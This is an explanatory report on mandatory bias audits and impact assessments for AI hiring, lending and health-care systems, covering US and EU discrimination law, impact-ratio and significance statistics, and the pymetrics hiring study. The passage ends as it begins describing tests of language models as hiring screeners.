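# Mandatory Audits and Impact Assessments for Preventing Discrimination by AI Systems

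## Discrimination by automated decisions, and the tools regulators use against it

Companies and public bodies use software to sort job applications, price loans, pick patients for extra care and decide who receives a benefit. These systems can leave people worse off because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Some governments now require organisations to check for this harm before anyone complains, either by testing the system (an audit) or by analysing in advance whom it could harm (an impact assessment). New York City requires bias audits of certain hiring tools, and Canada's federal government requires its departments to assess automated decision systems before using them. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers and some users of high-risk systems. US bank regulators have long examined lenders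 for discrimination.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for a customer service job and buys a tool that ranks the résumés. The firm that built the tool is the vendor, and the company that uses it to hire is the deployer. A recruiter reads only the top fifty résumés. The recruiter's involvement may be less of a safeguard than one would hope. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out that people tend to follow a computer's advice, and that many of the risks are similar whether a decision is fully or only partly automatic.

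### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment, which Europeans call direct discrimination, means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. If the vendor wrote a rule that took ten points off every résumé with a woman's name on it, that would be disparate treatment.

Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in Europe, is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, even if nobody intended the harm. Suppose the tool takes ten points off for any gap of more than a year between jobs. The rule does not mention sex, but if more women than men have such gaps because more of them stopped work to look after children, fewer women will reach the top fifty.

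US courts use a three-step test to decide whether a disparate impact is "unjustified". According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about a power company's job criteria, and Congress wrote the theory into Title VII, the employment statute, in 1991. The steps appear in *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, as published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces it.

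The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. A lopsided shortlist is not enough, because she has to tie it to the gap penalty or, if she can show that the parts of the decision process cannot be separated for analysis, to the process as a whole. This exception is important for software whose scoring is hard to break into parts. The disparity must also be substantial. A common measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who advance) divided by the highest group's rate.

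The burden then passes to the employer, who must show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. The employer might show, for example, that people with unbroken work histories stay longer in customer service. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, such as a version of the tool that ignores employment gaps and picks people who do the job about as well.

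EU law applies a proportionality test instead. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". Finding capable staff is a legitimate aim. Whether the gap penalty is appropriate depends on whether gaps predict anything about the work, and whether it is necessary depends partly on what else the company could have done. An alternative model without the penalty would therefore probably count against the employer in both the EU and the US, though US law considers alternatives in a separate step. Zuiderveen Borgesius regards the European standard as open-ended and often difficult to apply, since the answer depends on all the circumstances of the case. There is no numerical threshold that a vendor can use to establish that a tool is lawful.

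The two prohibitions can also conflict. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), candidates who had done well on a promotion exam sued a city for throwing out the results because of their racial pattern. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the candidates, holding that an employer may take such a race-based step only with "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise face disparate-impact liability. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests by race or sex. If a court treated the résumé ranking as such a test, the company could not fix it by adding ten points to every woman's score and would have to change the rule for everybody.

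### How a system comes to discriminate

A vendor can discriminate deliberately, and software makes this easy to hide. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks accidental indirect discrimination is probably more common. Drawing on Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, he describes several ways it can happen, most of which involve the training data, proxies, or the choice of what the system predicts.

Developers usually build a ranking tool by giving a program past cases and their outcomes, from which it finds the features that go with a good outcome. If people made the past decisions unfairly, the program reproduces the unfairness. In the 1980s, a British medical school used a program built on its old admission files. The program marked down women and applicants with an immigrant background, much as the staff had done before it. Amazon reportedly gave up a résumé-screening system because it had learned from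 historical data to prefer men for technical jobs.

Data can also mislead by leaving people out. Boston used a smartphone app to collect reports of bad roads, and if poorer districts had fewer smartphones, they would have sent in fewer reports. Police records can also create a feedback loop. Officers who patrol one district heavily record more crime there, and the records then justify more patrols. A résumé tool could create a similar loop if the vendor retrains it on the people it helped to hire.

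Deleting the column for sex or race works badly as a remedy because other columns hold the same information. A proxy is a variable that stands in for another, as a postcode can stand in for race. On a résumé, a graduation year reveals age, and the name of a women's college reveals sex. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls deletion naive for this reason. Removing the proxies as well would often discard information that matters for the job. Barocas and Selbst concluded that the only sure way to stop decisions from systematically disadvantaging a protected group was to accept less accuracy overall.

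The target, the thing the system predicts, is easier to overlook. A vendor can't measure directly whether someone is a "good employee", so it has to pick something it can measure. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of punctuality. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work and so arrive late more often, a tool that predicts punctuality will rank them lower even when they do the job better.

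The best-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to select patients for "high-risk care management", a program that offers extra attention from nurses and more appointments. They used records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the program, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors to consider.

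Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that predicted patients' medical costs for the next year, which its developers had taken as a measure of medical need. The algorithm did not use race, but the study found that at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. The score predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

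To measure the effect, the researchers ran a simulation. They replaced the healthier White patient just above the threshold with the sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated the swap until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally sick. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected for extra support rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital had yet achieved this increase with a new model.

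Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but received 17.7% of the automatic places, so the algorithm was already selecting them at a higher rate than White patients. An auditor who compared only selection rates would have seen no harm to them. To find the harm, the auditor would have to compare the patients' actual health, which requires health data and the recognition that cost might be the wrong thing to predict.

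*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) calls this kind of fault "label bias". Changing the target can correct it with little loss of predictive performance. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors, for total cost, avoidable cost and the number of active chronic conditions, and each predicted the others' outcomes reasonably well. They differed most in finding expensive patients. The patients whom the cost predictor placed in the top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all costs, against 12.1% for the weakest of the three. That gap is a real loss if the goal is to save money, but a small one if it is to help sick people. The results also make Barocas and Selbst's trade-off look less severe, at least where the original target was a poor one.

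Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the health-care model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They worry that an auditor who arrives after an institution has set its objective may certify an unequal policy. The selection rates above suggest that this concern is justified.

The cause of a disparity also affects the legal claim. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), Edwin Eboigbe of the University of Illinois matches a discriminatory rule in the code to disparate treatment and a pattern from skewed data to disparate impact. For an untested design choice, such as the target, Eboigbe finds that the relevant theory, a duty to investigate, is underdeveloped. Laws that require audits and assessments partly create that duty.

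### Why complaints catch so little

Discrimination law already covers the résumé tool. But enforcement mostly begins with a person who believes that an employer has wronged them, and the 950 applicants whose résumés nobody read have little evidence of that. They don't know about the gap penalty and can't see the other 999 résumés, so a woman with a gap cannot tell whether she was rejected because of the gap or because other candidates were better. Zuiderveen Borgesius makes the same point about a bank that refuses loans on its website, where the customer sees neither the reason nor the share of women whom the bank turns down. Yet the first step of the legal test calls for this sort of evidence. A court can order an employer to hand over records once a suit is under way, but the applicant needs grounds to sue first.

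A human recruiter's rejection is no more transparent, and Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that AI systems do not necessarily do worse than people. But software adds a chance to check the decisions. The tool scores all 1,000 résumés, and although the applicant cannot check the results, someone else can count them or run the test again if the company keeps the records.

The EEOC could in principle fill the gap. The statute, as quoted in J. J. Keller's *Title VII of The Civil Rights Act of 1964, as amended*, lets either an aggrieved person or an EEOC commissioner file a charge, so a case can start even if no victim has noticed discrimination. But the federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. The law firm Seyfarth reports in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the EEOC told its field offices in September 2025 to close all investigations of disparate-impact charges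 by the end of that month.

In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. According to the opinion, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps to serve a valid business purpose, and the applicant must identify an alternative that works equally well. By October, a proposal to rescind the EEOC's decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

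The Justice Department's opinion is an executive-branch position and does not change Title VII, as the National Law Review explains. The law firm Ogletree advised in July 2026 that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce the statute. But more of the burden of enforcement now falls on private plaintiffs, who have the least information about how the tool works.

### Four tools that do not need a complaint

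Regulators have four main ways of finding discrimination without waiting for a victim to notice it.

- A **bias audit** is a test of a system's decisions or behaviour for differences between protected groups, reported against stated criteria.
- An **impact assessment** is a documented analysis, usually made before use, of whom a system could harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it.
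- A **conformity assessment** is the procedure by which a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements before selling it.
- **Supervision** is routine inspection of a company by a regulator, who needs no complaint or suspicion to begin.

For the résumé tool, they would typically look like this:

| Tool | Who acts | When | On what evidence | With what output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | An auditor, often one whom the vendor or employer pays | Usually once the tool has a record of decisions, then at intervals | Counts of applicants and shortlisted candidates by group, or the scores that test résumés receive | A report of measured differences, which some laws make public |
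| Impact assessment | The employer | Before first use, and again after major changes | The tool's purpose, the vendor's documents, sometimes the views of people it affects | A written record of risks and safeguards, to inform the decision whether to go ahead |
| Conformity assessment | The vendor, for some products with an outside certifier | Before sale | Technical documents, test results, quality procedures | A declaration or certificate that the product meets the requirements |
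| Supervision | The regulator's examiners | On the regulator's schedule, while the tool is in use | Internal records, model files, interviews with staff | Findings for the company, often confidential, and sometimes an order to correct |

A single law can combine regulatory tools. The EU's AI Act provides for conformity assessments and also requires certain deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights.

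Suppose the gap penalty has been in the tool from the start. The vendor might catch it in a conformity assessment, but before the sale the vendor has no data on this employer's applicants. In an impact assessment, the employer could ask why gaps should count at all, just as a similar question might have shown that cost was a poor measure of medical need. But the employer also answers the question, and may not investigate it thoroughly. An auditor with a year of shortlists can measure the difference between men and women, but this doesn't settle whether the penalty is justified. An examiner can ask for the file in which the vendor compared the tool with and without the penalty, if the file exists and the regulator has the staff and the will to request it.

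## How outcome disparities are measured

Most bias audits start by calculating each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool advanced. Suppose the 1,000 résumés in the earlier example came from 500 men and 500 women, and the 50 that the recruiter reads came from 30 men and 20 women. The selection rate is 6% for men and 4% for women.

If $s_g$ is the selection rate of group $g$ and $s_{\max}$ is the highest rate of any group, the impact ratio is

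$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\max}}$$

For the women it is 4% divided by 6%, or 0.67.

Auditors can use a ratio to compare the disparity in a job that hires one applicant in twenty with the disparity in a job that hires half. But the ratio depends on which outcome they count. A tool that passes 90% of one group and 80% of another has an impact ratio of 0.89, which looks mild. The same tool rejects 10% of the first group and 20% of the second, so members of the second group are twice as likely to fail. American auditors count the favourable outcome, which makes gaps look small when most people pass.

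### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

The four-fifths rule is worded less strictly than its reputation suggests. Under the text reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), federal enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a higher ratio as such evidence. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies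 may look at a longer period or at how the same procedure worked elsewhere.

The 0.8 threshold mainly helps agencies decide which cases deserve attention. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls it the "dominant legal test for adverse impact", but that is accurate only for the first of the three steps US courts follow. An employer can still win with a ratio of 0.67 by justifying the practice, or lose with a ratio of 0.85.

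The EEOC is moving to withdraw the Guidelines through two separate plans, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). One would rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The other, which was at an earlier stage in July, would end the duty to keep records that allow an analysis of hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. The second plan may matter more for measurement, because calculating an impact ratio requires the records but not the Guidelines. Employers still have a reason to keep monitoring hiring outcomes, because Title VII has not changed. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) likewise reported that the Justice Department's June opinion "isn't a free pass" to stop statistical monitoring.

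### Telling a gap from luck

The ratio of 0.67 in the résumé example depends on very few people. If five women just below the cut had changed places with five men just above it, the shortlist would have been 25 and 25 and the ratio 1. An auditor therefore also needs to know how easily chance could produce a gap of this size.

The usual tool is the two-proportion z-test. Call the two selection rates $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the numbers of applicants $n_1$ and $n_2$. The auditor first works out the selection rate for both groups together, $\hat{p}$, and then divides the gap by the typical size of a gap that luck alone would cause:

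$$\hat{p} = \frac{s_1 n_1 + s_2 n_2}{n_1 + n_2} \qquad\qquad z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

The conventional threshold is 1.96. If the two groups had the same chance of selection, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about one time in twenty.

The ratio and the test can give opposite results. If an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the impact ratio is 0.6, well below the threshold, but z is only about 0.9. Even if everyone had the same 40% chance of selection, the two groups would differ by two or more people about half the time. If an employer instead selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the impact ratio is 0.9, well above the threshold, but z is about 7.1. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than once in a billion tries. At the men's rate, 500 more women would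 have been selected.

For the résumé tool, z is about 1.45, so the disparity could still be due to chance. Even with 1,000 applications, the evidence is inconclusive when only fifty people pass the screen. If the employer ran four such hiring rounds with the same result each time, the combined ratio would stay at 0.67 but z would rise to 2.9. It therefore helps that the Guidelines allow evidence from a longer period.

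Each measure is easy to misuse. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relied on the ratio because, with thousands of applicants, even minor differences become statistically significant. Twenty applicants are too few to show much either way, so a small employer would be wrong to treat a z of 0.9 as evidence that there is no disparity. Many analysts call a gap adverse impact only if it fails both tests, which screens out chance differences but also clears the employer with a shortfall of 500 women. The Guidelines' clause on smaller differences could cover that employer, but it gives no figure for when a difference is "practically" significant.

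### Scores and cut-offs

Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no, so the auditor has to decide which scores count as selection. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) had a language model rate candidates from 1 to 5 and then tried cut-offs of 3, 4 and 5. At 3, where nearly everyone passed, it found near parity between the sexes and between racial groups.

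That result was almost guaranteed. When 95% of all candidates pass and the two groups are the same size, the worst possible outcome is that 100% of one group and 90% of the other pass, so the ratio cannot fall below 0.9, however biased the scores are. Stricter cut-offs allow larger disparities. According to the study, the disparities it found could come from the model or from differences between the applicants, and a ratio does not show which.

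New York City's audit rules instead compare scores using the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor divides each group's scoring rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. This is convenient because a vendor's clients may use different cut-offs, or none. But few employers hire everyone in the top half, so the ratio may not match the disparity in actual hiring.

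Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. But the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 from the first group and 5 from the second. The interview rates are therefore 15% and 5%, which gives a ratio of 0.33 and a z of about 2.4. Most of the second group's above-median scores were close to the median and too low for an interview.

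The scoring rate can also show a disparity when the employer's decisions produce none. If 60 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in the other score above the median, the ratio is 0.67. But an employer who uses the tool only to reject the 20 lowest scorers might reject ten from each group, leaving no measurable disparity. On a coarse scale, only the top score may count as above the median. This would have happened in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, where the median of the 1-to-5 ratings was 4. An auditor who knows the employer's actual cut-off should use it, and one who doesn't would do better to report the ratio at several cut-offs.

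Even the right cut-off covers only one stage of hiring. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, point out that technical decisions made before the model runs, and human decisions made after it, can substantially change the final outcome. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells broader audits, but the arithmetic supports their point. If the same group comes out behind at every stage, the ratios multiply. A screening tool with a ratio of 0.9, followed by interviews at 0.85 and job offers at 0.9, gives an overall ratio of 0.69, which is below four-fifths even though every stage is above it.

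### Adding different jobs together

A vendor may screen applicants for hundreds of jobs, and it is simplest to put all the decisions into one table. The answer can then be badly wrong. Here is a made-up case with two jobs and 1,000 applications:

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 280 of 400 (70%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.86, for B | 1.9 |
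| Finance | 20 of 100 (20%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 0.50, for A | 3.7 |
| Both together | 300 of 500 (60%) | 220 of 500 (44%) | 0.73, for B | 5.1 |

The highly significant gap in the pooled row comes mostly from where people applied. Most of group A applied for the warehouse job, which accepts 68% of its applicants, and most of group B applied for the finance job, which accepts 36%. Pooling therefore makes the tool seem to treat group B badly, even though B's ratio is above 0.8 in the warehouse job and B does better than A in the finance job. It also hides the one clear disparity, A's ratio of 0.5 in finance.

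Pooling results across jobs can also hide disparities. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out.

Pooling can be justified because many jobs have too few applicants to test alone. An auditor can reduce the distortion it causes by comparing people within each job and then averaging the gaps. In the table, A is 10 percentage points ahead in one job and 20 behind in the other, so the simple average puts A 5 points behind, whereas the pooled row suggests A is ahead. But opposite gaps still offset each other in an average, and someone turned down for the finance job does not benefit from a warehouse model that accepts many applicants. The auditor therefore has to examine each job separately where there are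 enough applicants.

### Four million applications to one vendor's clients

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much this matters in practice. It uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

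Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers count these as rejections because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications and a recruiter was unlikely to go back to applicants who were not recommended.

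Pooled across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest ratio, between the rates for Black and White applicants, is 0.90. Averaging over positions instead of pooling lowers this ratio to 0.84, which is still above the four-fifths (0.80) threshold. The vendor's earlier analysis had also pooled the data and found nothing that would call for scrutiny.

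Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) met both conditions, compared with 47 of 883 (5.3%) for Asian applicants and four for White applicants.

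| Group | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of positions tested | Share of the group's applications that went to them | Extra recommendations at the top group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 10.6% | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 47 | 5.3% | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 647 |
| White | 4 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1,519 |

About a tenth of the positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications because the affected positions were large, with an average of nearly 490 applications from Black people each. Part of this is an effect of the method, as a gap in a large position reaches significance more easily. Counting people instead of applications, 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. (Stanford HAI's summary, which the researchers wrote, attaches the 26% figure to applicants, but it belongs to applications.)

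Grouping similar jobs hid nearly as much adverse impact as pooling all jobs. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with a combined ratio below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and it had only about ten positions.

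Looking at one trait at a time also hid disparities. Only 17 positions showed adverse impact on women as a whole, but 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women in particular. This figure may be somewhat too high, because Black women were compared with the most successful of many combinations of race and sex. The more groups an auditor compares, the more likely it is that the top group's success rate was partly due to chance.

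#### The correction for multiple tests

Someone who runs 1,000 significance tests, each with a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, should expect about 50 false alarms even if no real disparity exists. The researchers dealt with this by using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if only luck were at work. The analyst ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank $k$ for which

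$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The analyst then accepts the results up to that rank and drops the rest. With five tests and p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.2, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the analyst accepts the first three results. The fourth would have passed as a single test, but its p-value of 0.045 is above its limit of 0.04.

The correction aims to keep false alarms, on average, to no more than 5% of the accepted results, or about four of the 82 positions. Without it, 136 positions, or 17.6%, would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues report the corrected figure first but note that the uncorrected one may be as relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate a single employer. That seems right, because an employer with one job to fill runs one test, and results at 771 other positions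 have no bearing on whether its applicants had a fair chance.

#### How far the findings reach

About 60% of the applicants did not report their race. The researchers expect that they undercounted the harm, because they could not count affected people who left the question blank and could not test positions where too few applicants answered it. This reasoning is convincing for the number of people affected but less so for the ratios, which could be too high or too low if the applicants who answered differ from those who did not.

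The data are also aging, since they end in 2022, the year Harver acquired pymetrics. They cover models that score how applicants play games, and hiring tools that use language models to read résumés may do better or worse. Many of the applicants lived outside the United States (London is the most common city in the data), and the four-fifths rule has no legal force there. Harver did not respond to a request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

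The results also do not establish that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, and they could not tell whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. Stanford HAI wrote in its summary that the system "discriminated" against racial groups at these positions, a stronger claim than the paper's evidence supports. The paper does show that pooled results can appear acceptable even when dozens of individual positions would each justify an investigation.

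The cause of the gaps is uncertain. In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guesses that behaviour in the games acted as a proxy for race. One game measures people's appetite for risk by having them pop balloons, and Bana mentions a friend's remark that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line. She also suspects that the current employees on whom pymetrics trained its models were not very diverse. She says the study has no causal evidence for either idea.

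### Repeated rejection

Bommasani and colleagues also checked whether the same people were rejected everywhere they applied, which can happen when many employers buy tools from one vendor. No impact ratio can show this harm. Among people who applied to four positions, the tools rejected 10% from all four, and among those who applied to ten, they rejected 4% from all ten.

The researchers compared the share of people rejected from every position they applied for with the share expected if the decisions were unrelated, which they calculated from the rejection rate at each position. As a rough guide, four unrelated decisions at the average rejection rate of 41.8% would reject about 3% of people every time. The observed share was higher than the expected share for every number of applications, by far more than chance would explain.

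Some of the overlap arose because Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, and because 42 of its models served more than one employer. Someone who applied to two companies with the same model got the same score twice. But this happened to few people, so most of the overlap comes from different models that gave high scores to similar ways of playing the games.

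Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, the rate of repeated rejection matched the rate expected if decisions were unrelated. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess in their own data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

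The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his colleagues designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ. Some real applicants would fail at most firms even if every firm had its own recruiter and no software, and that alone would push repeated rejection above the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of data on applicant quality affects this finding, though not the one on adverse impact. The sample of frequent applicants is also small. Around 84% of people applied only once, and 522 applied exactly ten times, so the 4% is about twenty people.

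To simulate how a person might avoid being rejected everywhere, the researchers had pymetrics run a sample of applicants through 495 models and got usable results for 939 people. All of them would have been recommended by at least 52 models. But people don't apply to every job, so the researchers also limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually applied to. Under that limit, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been unrelated.

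An audit of one employer would miss the people whom the tools reject everywhere, and so would an audit of the vendor that only compared groups. These people do not necessarily share a protected characteristic, and if they don't, discrimination law may not cover them.

### Why the measures conflict

Equal selection rates are one of several definitions of fairness. An auditor could instead compare error rates by checking, for each group, what share of the people who would do the job well are selected, and what share of those who would do it badly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* reports the gap between groups in the first share as the "equal opportunity difference". An auditor could also check calibration, which means that a given score implies the same chance of success regardless of group. For yes-or-no decisions, this means that the people selected from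 each group go on to succeed equally often.

All three seem reasonable, but no tool can provide them together if the groups differ in their base rate, the share of applicants who would do the job well.

Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B would do the job well. The tool selects 48 of the 60 good candidates in group A and 8 of the 40 poor ones, 56 people in all. Each row below shows how many people it would have to select from group B to make one measure equal across the two groups.

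| What is equal | Selected from B | Impact ratio for B | Good candidates selected (A, B) | Poor candidates selected (A, B) | Success among those selected (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 38 (24 good) | 0.68 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 86%, 63% |
| Selection rates | 56 (30 good) | 1.00 | 80%, 100% | 20%, 37% | 86%, 54% |
| Success among those selected | 28 (24 good) | 0.50 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 6% | 86%, 86% |

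The example is not a trick of the numbers. Write $b$ for the base rate, $t$ for the share of good candidates the tool selects and $f$ for the share of poor ones. The selection rate is then

$$s = t\,b + f\,(1-b)$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups but $b$ is not, the selection rates can match only when $t = f$, which means the tool selects good and poor candidates equally often, as a lottery would. Such a tool is not calibrated, because 60% of the people it picked from group A would succeed, compared with 30% of those from group B. Even a tool that never made a mistake would select 60 people from A and 30 from B, giving an impact ratio of 0.5.

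A law that names one metric has therefore chosen among these ideas of fairness, even if legislators did not mean to. New York City's law names the impact ratio, which Galdon Clavell and González Sendino consider practical because it needs no information about who would have done well in the job. Employers rarely have that information because they never see rejected applicants do the work. The same authors call the ratio "limited and misleading" for judging whether a system is fair, and they ask whether the law is meant to secure proportional outcomes or equal treatment of individuals.

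In the first row of the example, the tool makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but its ratio is below four-fifths. In the second, a vendor has reached a perfect ratio by taking 18 more people from group B, only 6 of whom are good candidates. A tool can also have a good ratio and still cause harm, as with the health-care algorithm that selected Black patients at a higher rate than White ones while passing over many sicker Black patients.

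Defenders of equal selection rates reply that the base rates themselves may be wrong. An employer can't directly observe that 60 people in one group and 30 in the other "would do the job well", so it infers this from evidence such as supervisors' ratings. If the supervisors are biased, the error rates and the calibration check will be biased too. Selection rates can be calculated without judging anyone's merit. How much weight to give the ratio of selection rates therefore depends largely on how much one trusts the outcome data.

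When those data are missing or suspect, the ratio is probably the best first check available, but it is a poor standard for deciding whether a tool passes. US disparate-impact law uses it in roughly this way, since a low ratio only raises the question of whether the practice is justified. To answer that question, an employer has to collect evidence on people the tool would normally reject. Bana advises employers to let a subset of applicants, ideally a random one, through the first stage and see how they fare.

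## Testing whether a system treats like cases differently

When a hiring tool advances fewer women than men, the impact ratio doesn't show whether the tool responded to their sex or to something else in their résumés. A paired test can distinguish the two. The auditor makes two copies of one résumé that differ only in a signal of a protected characteristic, such as the name, and submits both. If the tool gives David Miller 76 points and Susan Miller 71, the name explains the difference, unless the tool's scores vary at random. A single name may affect scores in an unusual way, so the auditor repeats the test with many names and résumés. Because the applicants are invented, the auditor doesn't have to ask real applicants for their race or sex.

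### From housing tests to fictitious résumés

The method grew out of civil rights work. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, describe large audits of the US housing market in the 1970s, in which real people went looking for homes. The audits showed that Black tenants and buyers faced discrimination across the country. But two testers never match perfectly, and researchers later turned to correspondence studies, in which they send fictitious applications by post or online.

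In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with résumés bearing distinctively White or distinctively Black names. Those with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026).

The 83,000-application experiment that served as a comparison for the pymetrics data is a much larger study of the same kind. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing from the employer by 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The average gap between men and women was not significant, but the standard deviation was 2.7 points, so some companies favoured men and others women. A regulator therefore can't clear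 a particular employer based on an industry average.

Human recruiters would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so researchers who test employers vary other details at random and compare averages over many applications. With software, a tester can make a cleaner comparison by submitting the same résumé twice and changing only the name.

### What tests of language models have found

Gao and colleagues adapted Kline's design to fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

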